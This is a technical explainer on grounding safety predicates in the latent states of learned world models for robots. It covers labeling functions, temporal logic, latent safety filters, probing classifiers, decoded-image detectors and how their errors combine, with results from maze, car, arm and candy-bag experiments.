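# Attaching safety predicates to the latent states of learned world models

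## What does it mean to attach a safety predicate to a latent state?

A world model is a machine-learned model of an environment. It compresses the output of a camera or other sensor into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how that list will change when a robot takes a given action. Engineers use world models to predict the results of a plan before a robot carries it out. A safety predicate is a statement that is true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is touching an obstacle" or "the liquid has spilled". Attaching a predicate to a latent state means choosing a rule that takes the list of numbers and returns true or false. Any safety check inside the model needs such a rule because training doesn't specify what the numbers mean.

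Control theorists used predictive models to choose actions in the 1960s and 1970s, but they wrote most of those models by hand, as equations or simulators (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, *stable-worldmodel*, 2026). Learned world models became prominent in 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a simulation that its own neural networks generated. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research that followed, which now covers robotics, driving, games and video generation.

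### The parts of a world model

The encoder $e$ turns an observation $o_t$ at time $t$ into a latent state $z_t = e(o_t)$. Ha and Schmidhuber's encoder compressed a 64-by-64-pixel image into 32 numbers. Many later encoders also use earlier observations, because a single image does not show how fast something is moving.

The latent dynamics $f$ predict the next latent state from the current one and an action, $\hat z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)$, where the hat marks a prediction. Feeding the prediction back in gives $\hat z_{t+2} = f(\hat z_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$, and so on for as many steps as a plan needs. These states are imagined, meaning that they are predicted rather than encoded from observations. A carelessly chosen starting vector may not correspond to any observation the model ever received, so *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters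 and Bajcsy, 2025) starts each imagined run from the encoding of a real observation. It also stops each run after 25 steps to limit drift.

Some world models add a decoder, which maps a latent state back to an image, so a person can at least look at a picture of an imagined collision. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero has no decoder, and neither do the joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to predict latent states without reconstructing pixels. In these models, a person can inspect only the latent vector.

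### A ball, a maze and a block

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, use a small test setting in which a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze toward a goal in a physics simulator. At the start of each episode, the simulator places a block at random in one of the maze's seven free cells. The encoder of their basic world model receives the ball's position and velocity as numbers, as a robot's motion sensors would supply them. It also receives the current and previous camera images, which are its only source of information about the block's position. The encoder turns these inputs into 192 numbers.

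The proposition is "contact", meaning that the ball has touched a wall or the block. One action in the maze is a run of five pushes, so a snapshot at the end of the action could miss a touch partway through. Mootz and colleagues therefore treat "contact" as true of a state if a touch happened at any point during the action that led to it, and the term has that meaning below.

### Labels and temporal logic

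Verification needs a description of a system that specifies which relevant facts hold in each state. The standard one is the labeled transition system. RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Transition systems* define it as a tuple $(S, Act, \rightarrow, I, AP, L)$: a set of states, a set of actions, a relation that lists which state can follow which under which action, the initial states, a set $AP$ of atomic propositions, and a labeling function $L$. An atomic proposition is a true-or-false statement about one moment that does not break down into simpler statements. The labeling function $L : S \to 2^{AP}$ assigns to each state the set of propositions true in it. With $AP = \{\text{contact}, \text{goal}\}$, a state in which the ball hits something in the goal cell has the label $\{\text{contact}, \text{goal}\}$, and a state in which it rolls down a corridor without touching anything has the empty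 set.

A labeled Markov decision process models actions whose outcomes are uncertain. It keeps the labels but replaces the transition relation with the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ from state $s$ under action $a$. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) uses this model and adds a reward for each state and action.

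A run through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ has a trace, the sequence $L(s_0)\,L(s_1)\,L(s_2)\dots$ of label sets. Katoen stresses in his *Model Checking* lectures that only the atomic propositions of states are observable, not the states themselves. Whether a run satisfies a formula depends only on its trace, so if $L$ is wrong about contact, the rest of the verification procedure has no other way to determine whether contact occurred.

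Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for stating which traces are acceptable. Amir Pnueli proposed it for computer programs in 1977, and roboticists have since adopted it. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives a tutorial. Formulas combine atomic propositions with "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$) and operators about time. The basic time operator here is "until". The formula $\varphi\,\mathcal{U}\,\psi$ holds at position $i$ of a trace if $\psi$ holds at some position $j \ge i$ and $\varphi$ holds at every position from $i$ up to, but not including, $j$. In the maze, $\text{slow}\;\mathcal{U}\;\text{past-block}$ requires the ball to pass the block eventually and to keep its speed down until it has.

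"Eventually" is a special case of "until": $\mathcal{F}\,\psi$ abbreviates $\text{true}\;\mathcal{U}\;\psi$, so $\psi$ must hold now or later. If $\mathcal{F}\,\text{stopped}$ holds when the brake comes on, the ball comes to rest then or later. "Always" is defined as $\mathcal{G}\,\varphi = \neg\mathcal{F}\neg\varphi$, which means that $\varphi$ holds now and at every later moment. The main safety rule of the maze is $\mathcal{G}\,\neg\text{contact}$. The operators can be nested and combined. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that must eventually deliver a package while always avoiding collisions, which is written $\mathcal{F}\,\text{deliver} \wedge \mathcal{G}\,\neg\text{collision}$.

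Model checking determines whether a model satisfies such a formula, or with what probability. It needs an explicit model, and nobody has one for a busy warehouse. Delgrange proposes that the agent learn a world model that a model checker can analyze, and keep measuring how much that model differs from the real environment.

### The grounding condition

With a world model in play there are two sets of states to label. Each physical state $x$ has its true label $L(x)$, whether or not anyone knows it. Each latent state $z$ needs a label too, from some second function $\bar L$. Write $E(x)$ for the latent state that results when the sensors record $x$ and the encoder processes the recording. Grounding the labels means securing one condition:

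$$\bar L(E(x)) = L(x) \quad \text{for every reachable physical state } x.$$

Delgrange and colleagues formally assume this condition, that the map into the latent space preserves labels. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) uses "grounding" in the same sense, for a labeling function that ties abstract symbols to states of an environment. This is narrower than the symbol grounding problem in philosophy, which concerns how symbols come to mean anything at all.

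If the condition holds, a real run $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ and its encoding $E(x_0), E(x_1), E(x_2), \dots$ have the same trace, so every LTL formula has the same truth value on both. If the condition fails at even one reachable state, any run through that state has different physical and latent traces, and a proof about the latent trace no longer establishes the same property for the physical one.

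"Reachable" limits the requirement to states that the system can enter from its starting conditions under its controller, so the label of a ball embedded halfway inside a wall does not matter. The condition therefore depends on the controller. A new planner may steer the ball into situations the old one never produced, and the labels must then be right there too.

A condition weaker than equality is enough for safety alone. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) requires only that the safety score of a latent state never exceed the true safety of any reachable physical state behind it. A latent state scored as safe is then safe, though one scored as unsafe may be safe too. This condition protects $\mathcal{G}\,\neg\text{contact}$, but it doesn't show that the ball reaches its goal. A rule that labels everything "contact" would satisfy it.

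### Why a hand-built model gets its labels nearly free

In a standard example from Nakamura and colleagues, a simulated car has the state $(p^x, p^y, \theta)$, its position and heading, and must avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.5 meters at the origin. The car is in collision exactly when $(p^x)^2 + (p^y)^2 < 0.5^2$. The labeling function is one line of algebra because whoever chose the coordinates knows what they mean. *Labelling Function*, a documentation page for MASA, a library that adds labels to simulated environments, gives a similar one-line example in code that returns "unsafe" whenever the variable named x is below zero.

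Labels are easy to compute from coordinates, but the coordinates must first be measured. MASA computes labels from observations rather than from the simulator's hidden state, so its labels are only as good as the observations. *PlatoLTL* (2026) acknowledges that most work on training agents with LTL, including its own, assumes a labeling function that is always correct, whereas a deployed robot would have to estimate labels through perception.

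In the maze, the simulator stores the positions of ball and block, so checking for "contact" again means comparing distances. None of the 192 latent numbers is assigned to the block's position, and training gives none of them a fixed meaning. Applying the same rotation to every latent state, and adjusting the dynamics to match, leaves the squared prediction error unchanged. Training that minimizes this error therefore does not favor either version, yet the same inequality on the seventeenth number picks out different physical situations after the rotation. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training objective of the JEPA model it builds on contains no supervision from physical states or safety, and that the model's latent states need not expose the quantities on which physical constraints depend.

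Constraints defined in physical or observation space have to be translated into the latent space, and *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) lists this translation among the main obstacles to safe control with world models. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, keep the hand-written regions and restrict the encoder so that they can compute where those regions map in the latent space. The more common approach is to learn $\bar L$ by training a predicate detector on observations labeled safe or unsafe. Some hazards have no hand-written region to translate. For example, Nakamura and colleagues wanted a robot arm to lift an open bag of candy without spilling it, and a spill is easy to recognize in a picture but very hard to write as an inequality. When $\bar L$ is learned, however, the grounding condition is an empirical claim rather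 than true by construction.

### Where errors enter

A labeling error is either a missed hazard, where an unsafe state is labeled "safe", or a false alarm, where a safe state is labeled "unsafe". A detector usually outputs a score, and moving the threshold on that score makes one error rarer and the other more common. Mootz and colleagues found that this tradeoff can be steep when they tested latent safety filters in the maze. These filters read the latent state and replace a proposed action when they predict a failure. On the 192-number latent state, a filter tuned to let through about one hazardous action in five blocked 4 percent of the safe actions. When it was tuned to let through one in fifty, it blocked 30 percent of the safe actions, and at one in five hundred it blocked 67 percent.

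Errors of both kinds can come from four places.

An action in the maze is hazardous if the ball touches something during the five pushes or the braking that follows. Mootz and colleagues trained all their encoders and classifiers on earlier labels that did not count touches during the pushes. If the ball struck the block mid-push and then braked without touching anything, the action was labelled safe. A detector that reproduced those labels perfectly would miss every such hazard, yet it would get a perfect score when tested against the same labels. The paper's evaluation uses the corrected labels.

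**The encoder.** The fiber of a latent state $z$ is the set of all physical states that the encoder $E$ maps to it, $E^{-1}(z) = \{x : E(x) = z\}$. Every state in the fiber gets the same label as $z$. Suppose the encoder keeps the ball's position and velocity but drops the block. Then a ball that has just hit the block and a ball rolling through the same spot with the block elsewhere can't be distinguished if their positions and velocities match, so any label for $z$ that marks collisions is wrong for one of them. Information may also be lost before encoding, if the camera doesn't record the difference. A better encoder can keep information that the old one discarded, but it can't recover what is missing from the observation.

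Even if the latent state holds the block's position, the classifier may put the boundary between safe and unsafe states in the wrong place because it lacks examples or capacity. From the outside, this is hard to tell apart from a bad encoder. Mootz and colleagues caution that their refusal rates describe the classifiers they trained and do not show how well the best possible classifier on each latent state would perform.

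**The predicted dynamics.** The grounding condition concerns $E(x)$, the encoding of a real situation. A planner applies the detector to imagined states, and the result can be wrong about what will really happen even if the condition holds everywhere. If the model predicts that the ball will stop short of the block, the detector correctly reports "no contact" for that imagined state, but the real ball hits the block. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, deliberately produced this failure. They trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The car covered more ground per step than the model predicted, and the existing latent safety filters they tested failed to keep it from hitting an obstacle.

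Kim and colleagues note that a safety value computed from an imagined run reflects errors in both the predicted latent states and the learned map from latent state to safety value. One can partly separate these errors after the robot has carried out the action, by encoding the new observation and running the detector again. If the detector is right on the encoded state but was wrong on the imagined one, the error came from the dynamics. If it is wrong on both, at least part of the error came from the encoder, the detector or the labels used to train them, and telling these apart requires access to the true physical state.

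## How are predicates read off latent states by trained classifiers?

To train a predicate detector, engineers record a robot's runs, and a person or a simulator labels each observation as safe or unsafe. The engineers then encode the observations as latent states $z$ and train a function $\ell(z)$ to be positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. The failure set is the set of latent states with negative scores, $\{z : \ell(z) < 0\}$. Nakamura and colleagues built their latent safety filter this way, and later filters extend their design.

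### Training the classifier

Write $o^+$ for an observation labeled safe, $o^-$ for one labeled unsafe, and $e$ for the encoder. The classifier minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{o^+}\max\big(0,\ \delta-\ell(e(o^+))\big)+\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{o^-}\max\big(0,\ \delta+\ell(e(o^-))\big),$$

where $\delta$ is a positive constant. A safe observation adds to the loss until its score reaches $\delta$, and an unsafe one until its score falls to $-\delta$. Without $\delta$, the classifier could reach zero loss by scoring every state zero. Dividing each sum by its own count gives the two classes equal weight, so a hundred spills matter as much in total as ten thousand uneventful frames. The loss doesn't reward scores beyond $\pm\delta$, which means that the size of a score doesn't measure how far the robot is from failure.

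Nakamura and colleagues trained the classifier together with the world model in simulation, but for their real robot they trained the world model first and the classifier afterwards. Joint training can help if the classification error also adjusts the encoder, because this trains the encoder to keep the information the labels depend on. A classifier trained afterwards on a frozen model is a probe. Adding another predicate then takes only new labels and a short training run, but the probe can use only the information the encoder already keeps.

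### From present failure to unavoidable failure

The classifier labels only the present moment. In the maze, a ball rolling toward the block too fast to stop has not touched anything yet, so "no contact" is the right label, but it comes too late to be useful. The filter therefore computes a second function, the safety value $V$, from a version of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

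$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat z')\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\hat z'$ is the imagined state that follows $z$ under action $a$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over outcomes if the model's predictions are random. $V(z)$ is the lower of the present score and the highest expected value of the next state that any action can give. When predictions are not random, $V(z)$ is the lowest score the run will reach if the robot does its best to avoid failure, so a negative value means that failure is unavoidable.

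Suppose the ball's present score is 0.8 and even the best available push leads to a collision with value −0.6. Then $V = \min(0.8, -0.6) = -0.6$, which warns the filter one step before the collision. Now suppose the classifier wrongly gives the collision a score of 0.3 and no later state scores lower. Then $V$ rises to 0.3, and the warning disappears from the earlier state too. A single missed hazard can therefore remove the warning from all the states leading up to it.

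One of the latent states in these experiments had 544 numbers, far too many for an exact solution, so Nakamura and colleagues approximated $V$ by reinforcement learning on imagined runs. They also added a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1,

$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat z')\big]\Big\},$$

which guarantees a unique solution. When the robot is running, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action. If the predicted state's value is at or below a threshold, the filter substitutes an action from a policy trained to keep the value high. Zero is the right threshold in theory. The experiments used 0.4 for a simulated arm and 0.3 for the real one, which makes the filter step in earlier.

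### What the filter achieved

For the simulated car with the round obstacle, a conventional grid computation gave the correct safety value of every state. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 2,000 runs of random driving and took the labels from the simulator's record of the car's position. They scored the filter by F1, which combines precision (the share of states given a label for which that label is correct) with recall (the share of states that should have the label and are given it). The filter working from images scored 0.984, and one given the car's true position and heading scored 0.987.

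F1 does not distinguish missed hazards from false alarms, and the two filters differed in which error they made more often. The image-based filter, which had the slightly worse F1, called an unsafe state safe in 0.3 percent of all test states, against 1.1 percent for the other filter. It raised false alarms in 2.1 percent, against 0.8 percent. Although it missed fewer hazards, it kept the car safe slightly less often, for 240 of the 250 starting states where a perfect controller could stay safe, against 246 for the other filter.

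In another run, the world model learned only from cars that drove straight or turned left. The filter then labeled states unsafe if the car needed a right turn to escape. The failure labels had not changed, but the model had never learned the effect of turning right.

A harder simulated task required a robot arm to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, a rule that a simple distance check can't express. In one unsafe run, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier correctly flagged only the end of the run, at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 trials, the filter cut the share of runs with a toppled block from 36 to 20 percent and raised successful lifts from 64 to 80 percent. A competing method used the same world model and classifier but estimated the risk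 of failure instead of $V$. At its stricter setting, blocks toppled in 22 percent of runs and the task was left unfinished in 70 percent.

The real robot had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. Its world model learned from 1,300 runs, including 150 demonstrations that spilled candy. People labeled the images by hand. The team deliberately trained a bad controller on demonstrations with the bag sealed, so that careless lifting spilled nothing. Without the filter, this controller spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled candy in four, and in three of those it spilled only one Skittle.

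The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colors but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the failure comes from the learned dynamics. The encoder may encode an M&M's bag similarly to a Skittles bag, but the model has no data on how the stiffer bag moves. They claim no formal guarantee for the filter, since the world model, the classifier and the value function can each be wrong.

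### Defining a predicate by example

A filter of this kind has one failure set, and changing that set means training a new value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the hazard at run time with a picture of it. The encoder turns the picture into a latent state $z_c$, and the system treats any state sufficiently similar to $z_c$ as a failure. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two latent states after a small network called a projector has transformed both.

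The projector is the part trained with labels. In the car experiment, it learned from pairs of images to give high similarity when the car was in nearly the same place in both. Agrawal and colleagues then set the similarity threshold on 3,000 separate images using conformal prediction, a statistical method that picks a threshold from held-out examples. They counted two images as a match if the car's positions were within 0.5 meters, and aimed to recognize at least 99.5 percent of matching pairs. To prepare the filter for images chosen later, they trained one value function $V(z; z_c)$ with randomly drawn training images as $z_c$.

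The table compares versions of the filter on the simulated car. In the source's "false positive rate", the positives must be the safe states, because the reported precision and recall imply that about 78 percent of test states were positives. A false positive is therefore an unsafe state classified as safe. "Runs kept safe" covers runs started from 250 states where staying safe was possible.

| Version | Unsafe states missed | F1 | Runs kept safe |
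|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for one fixed hazard | 4.1% | 0.980 | 90.8% |
| AnySafe | 8.2% | 0.971 | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 0.933 | 83.6% |
| AnySafe with only projected states as input | 11.3% | 0.938 | 50.4% |

AnySafe came close to the fixed filter in F1 but missed 8.2 percent of unsafe states, twice the fixed filter's share. However, it was tested on 50 different hazards and the fixed filter on only one. The 8.2 percent doesn't contradict the 99.5 percent target, which applies to the similarity score and not to the value function learned from it. Without the projector, the filter missed almost half of all unsafe states but still had an F1 of 0.933. In the last version, the projector discarded the car's heading because similarity of position doesn't depend on it. The filter needs the heading to steer, and only half the runs stayed safe.

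In a test with a real robot arm sweeping chocolates across a table, AnySafe recognized a forbidden region between two regions for which the researchers had trained fixed filters. None of the fixed filters flagged it. The method still needs many labels for the projector, and Agrawal and colleagues tested it only with hazard images of a kind included in the world model's training data.

Embedding Temporal Logic applies the same idea to whole temporal formulas. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, define an atomic proposition by a set of target images, a distance between latent vectors and a threshold $\epsilon$. The proposition is true when the current vector lies within $\epsilon$ of the nearest target:

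$$\min_{z_g \in \text{targets}} d(z, z_g) \le \epsilon.$$

The usual temporal operators then combine such propositions. In one example the targets show a gripper that has not grasped an object, and $\epsilon$ is 0.409. Over four frames the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The proposition holds in the first three frames and fails in the fourth, so "always not grasped" is false for this run. The monitor uses real observations as they arrive, so it avoids the errors of imagined states but can't warn about a plan in advance.

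Kapoor and colleagues set $\epsilon$ either by maximizing F1 on labeled runs or by using conformal prediction to favor recall. For a simulated car reaching a goal, conformal prediction raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 but lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. On three simulated manipulation tasks, the F1-based version averaged 0.817, compared with 0.790 and 0.751 for two other monitors that use latent vectors. Its scores ranged from 0.961 for picking and placing an object to 0.593 for sorting blocks.

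On five recordings of real robots, the monitor's mean F1 was 0.813, against 0.390 for a vision-language model that answered questions about each frame. The comparison is weak evidence about current vision-language models, because the one tested was a two-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL from 2024. The monitor got the order of events right in four of the five recordings. In the fifth, the latent vectors for different stages of the task overlapped, so no distance threshold could separate them.

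### Reading propositions from a language model

A language model's internal activations, the vectors it computes for each word or word fragment, can also serve as a latent state. The propositions are then facts that the input text states. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) probed for such facts in short texts about beakers of colored liquid and in a text adventure game. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) built whole propositions from smaller parts. Its method should recover LivesIn(Greg, Peru) and LivesIn(Laura, Italy) from the text "Greg lives in Peru. Laura lives in Italy."

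The first step uses one linear probe for each of four categories: names, countries, occupations and foods. Each probe compares an activation with the average activation for every value in its category and returns the best match, or nothing if no match is strong enough. In a text about where Greg and Laura live, the probes find both names and the countries Peru and Italy, but not who lives in which country.

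The second step matches each country, occupation or food to a name. Earlier work had found that activations contain a component marking which words belong together. Feng and colleagues located it in a "binding subspace" of 50 dimensions out of 5,120, and their method picks the name most similar to each item within that subspace. To test whether the model uses this component, they swapped it between two names, and the model's answers about the two people swapped too. Swaps in random subspaces didn't have this effect. A safety predicate with two arguments, such as "the gripper is touching the glass", raises the same matching problem, because detecting a gripper, a glass and a touch somewhere in the scene doesn't establish which objects are touching.

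Each test text described two people through six propositions. The probes, trained only on simple template sentences, recovered all six in 97 percent of template texts, 55 percent of short stories and 26 percent of Spanish translations. Asking the model directly did better, at 100, 93 and 40 percent. When the instruction "Always answer the opposite" preceded the template texts, direct questions recovered all six propositions in 7 percent of cases and the probes in 98 percent, so the activations still held the right facts when the answers were wrong. With three people in the text, however, the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second from the third.

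### How much a probe's accuracy proves

High accuracy on held-out data means that a detector's labels usually match the annotators' labels on states like those in the test. Researchers need further evidence for stronger conclusions, such as that the world model has learned to track the hazard, because a powerful probe can learn the task by itself.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect on ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's vectors. For comparison, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same probes to predict those tags. The random tags follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can only memorize them. A small neural network scored 97.3 percent on the real task and 92.8 percent on the random one, while a linear probe scored 97.2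 and 71.2 percent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. The neural network's selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its success on the real task is weak evidence about what ELMo's vectors encode. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this test's assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. If a representation clearly encodes which word is present, the probe can memorize the random labels more easily, so the control score partly reflects the representation.

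Another useful comparison is with a probe on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on a language model with random weights could partly predict whether film reviews were positive. Random layers still pass on information about their input, and a probe can use it. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), which studies geometric constraints in language models, adds a baseline that uses only the raw input. In the maze, the equivalent would be to train one probe on the outputs of a random encoder and another on the camera images. If both detect contact as well as the probe on the trained model does, that probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model learned anything about contact during training.

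Whether $z$ encodes a predicate directly or the classifier computes it from other information in $z$ matters less for labeling than for interpretability research. A classifier that works out contact from the positions in $z$ is a good detector if it is right on every reachable state. Memorization is still a danger because memorized labels may not carry over to new situations.

A probe might also score well just by tracking elapsed time, because blocks fall and candy spills late in a run. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) therefore requires its probes on video models to beat a baseline that uses only elapsed time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies a stricter control, shuffling the true labels among states at the same position in a sequence and retraining the probes. All 50 original probes beat their shuffled versions. Applying this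 control to robot runs would show whether a spill detector relies on more than elapsed time.

A model may not use the information that a probe correctly reads from its latent states. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models trained to count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to objects, yet replacing those parts didn't change the model's answer. In middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes could recover little from them. If a world model's encoder records the block's position but its latent dynamics don't use it, a contact probe will work on encoded observations but fail on the imagined states that a planner relies on.

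*Excess Separability* (2026) states the consensus that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that point in the network. A nonlinear classifier might still find it, although *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that nonlinear probes tend to be less selective. Whether any classifier could succeed depends on what the latent state contains.

Accuracy is misleading when hazards are rare, even for a detector that uses the right information. In one of the car tests by Kapoor and colleagues, the monitor had to report when the car entered a forbidden zone, and it was correct in 96.5 percent of frames. Its recall was 0.94 and its precision 0.69, so it missed 6 percent of the frames in the zone, and 31 percent of its alarms were false. These figures imply that the car was in the zone in only about 7 percent of frames, so a detector that never raised an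 alarm would have been correct about 93 percent of the time.

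## Can the predicate be evaluated on decoded predictions instead?

A predicate detector does not have to read the latent numbers. If the world model has a decoder $g$, the decoder can turn an imagined state $\hat z$ into a picture, and an ordinary image detector $D$ can then check the picture for contact:

$$\bar L(\hat z) = D(g(\hat z)).$$

A decoder can also produce a structured scene, such as a list of objects and their positions. A hand-written distance rule then supplies the label.

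Checking decoded images is attractive because pixels, unlike latent coordinates, keep their meaning when engineers retrain the world model. A detector trained on real photographs also needs no new labels for latent states. *InstaDrive* (2026), for example, ran an existing object detector on its generated driving scenes. People can judge the images too. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team adapted a video generator to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras would record, and human evaluators scored each eight-second clip. Their scores ranked eight robot controllers accurately, though the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. The team also edited hazards into the starting images, found unsafe behavior in the resulting clips and reproduced examples of it on real robots.

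If the encoder maps different physical situations to the same latent state, decoding can't recover the difference between them. If the encoder leaves a block out of the latent state, the block may still appear in the decoded picture, but its position is a guess.

### How the errors add up

Three learned components now stand between a plan and its label. Suppose the dynamics predict the wrong contact status for the ball in 2 percent of cases, the decoder draws a picture that misrepresents the latent state's contact status in 3 percent, and the detector misreads 1 percent of decoded pictures. The label is right whenever all three work, so

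$$P(\text{wrong label}) \le 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.06.$$

This is the union bound, and it holds however the errors depend on one another. At least one error occurs in $1 - 0.98 \times 0.97 \times 0.99 \approx 5.9\%$ of cases if the errors are independent, and in 3% if they overlap as much as possible.

Correlation therefore can't push the average above 6 percent, but it can concentrate the errors. If they all fall in the 5 percent of situations where the block stands somewhere unusual, the three rates there are 40, 60 and 20 percent. These add up to 120 percent, so they give no useful bound. A planner that often enters such situations will get wrong labels far more than 6 percent of the time. Correlation also weakens cross-checks, since a second detector can't find a block that the decoder left out of the picture. When contact is rare, a pipeline that never reports it could also stay within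 6 percent.

### A detector trained on real images

The detector's 1 percent error rate has to be measured on decoded pictures, because its error rate on real ones can be a very poor estimate. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, measured the difference while comparing ways to predict a robot's safety from recent camera images. They used a simulated racing car that had to stay on the track, a simulated cart that had to keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright, and a small physical "Donkey Car" that had to stay in its lane.

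Mao and colleagues tested monolithic predictors, which map recent images directly to a future safety label, and composite predictors, which first forecast a later latent state or image and then pass it to a separate safety evaluator. They expected the composite design to do better over long horizons, and on the racing car the best composite version did. Its F1 was 94.6 at 60 steps and 79.0 at 180 steps, compared with 88.0 and 75.1 for the best monolithic version. The advantage isn't general, because another composite version fell to 61.5 at 180 steps, and on the Donkey Car the best composite did no better than a plain monolithic network. The composites did miss fewer hazards on the racing car at 180 steps, but they still labeled about a third of unsafe cases safe (34 to 36 percent, compared with 43 to 54 percent for the monolithic predictors).

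For each task, the team tested the evaluators on 500 hand-labeled predicted images that differed strongly from the training images. "Missed" below is the share of unsafe images that the evaluator classified as safe.

| Task and evaluator | F1, normal images | F1, shifted predictions | Missed, normal | Missed, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, image | 99.6 | 63.9 | 0.4% | 52.8% |
| Racing car, latent | 98.8 | 65.7 | 2.2% | 30.8% |
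| Racing car, adapted image | 97.1 | 81.7 | 0.6% | 7.1% |
| Cart pole, image | 99.7 | 67.2 | 0.5% | 21.5% |
| Cart pole, latent | 99.7 | 69.1 | 0.6% | 18.3% |
| Cart pole, adapted image | 99.1 | 76.5 | 1.3% | 16.7% |
| Donkey Car, image | 96.2 | 93.0 | 2.7% | 18.3% |
| Donkey Car, latent | 97.2 | 92.2 | 3.1% | 12.0% |
| Donkey Car, adapted image | 96.1 | 94.1 | 3.2% | 9.2% |

In the racing car task, an evaluator that missed 1 hazard in 240 on normal images missed more than half on shifted predictions. Reading the latent state directly reduced missed hazards in all three tasks but did not eliminate them.

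The adapted evaluator adjusts to each picture without new labels. It makes several altered copies, for instance by rotating the picture or changing its contrast, and averages its outputs for them. One training step then updates the evaluator to make that average more confident. This makes the evaluator less sensitive to blur and similar artifacts, but it can't correct a clear picture of the wrong scene. Mao and colleagues use a separate conformal calibration step to widen the uncertainty for unfamiliar runs.

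### False scenes and missing objects

A world model can decode a clear image of the wrong scene. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 simulated control tasks. Given an image of an unfamiliar maze, the model could redraw the agent and the goal in the right places but with walls from a maze in its training data. This error arises in the encoder and decoder, before the model predicts anything. A contact detector run on the decoded image would then check the agent against the wrong walls and ignore the real ones.

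Image similarity fell from 38.3 decibels on ten familiar tasks to 17.3 on ten unfamiliar ones. Further training on the unfamiliar tasks raised it to 38.0. An existing encoder and decoder trained on much more varied data scored about 36.5 on both sets without adjustment.

Hansen and Wang also describe models whose predictions do not depend on the action, and longer predictions that become physically impossible, such as a ball that teleports back into play in Pong. They trace all of these failures to situations rare in the training data. If they are right, the errors in the chain are correlated in a harmful way, because one unusual block position can cause errors in the encoder, the dynamics and the decoder at once.

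Their proposed warning signal decodes an imagined state, encodes the picture again and measures the change:

$$u = \lVert \hat z - e(g(\hat z)) \rVert.$$

After correction for the amount of motion in the scene, $u$ had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with the quality of the predicted video. The check needs no labels and can run during operation, but it compares the model only with itself, so it does not detect a false wall that survives re-encoding.

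Omissions are harder to notice than distortions. *Extended Field of View Analysis for VideoGAN-based Trajectory Generation* (2026) reports that its model usually keeps track of vehicles in the traffic it generates, even when they leave the frame and return, but that in long scenes some cars slowly vanish while waiting at red lights. Scenes represented as lists of objects can have omissions too. The model in *From Vicious to Virtuous Cycles* (2026), which divides a video into separate objects, sometimes gives extremely small objects no entry of their own, so a distance rule can't test them.

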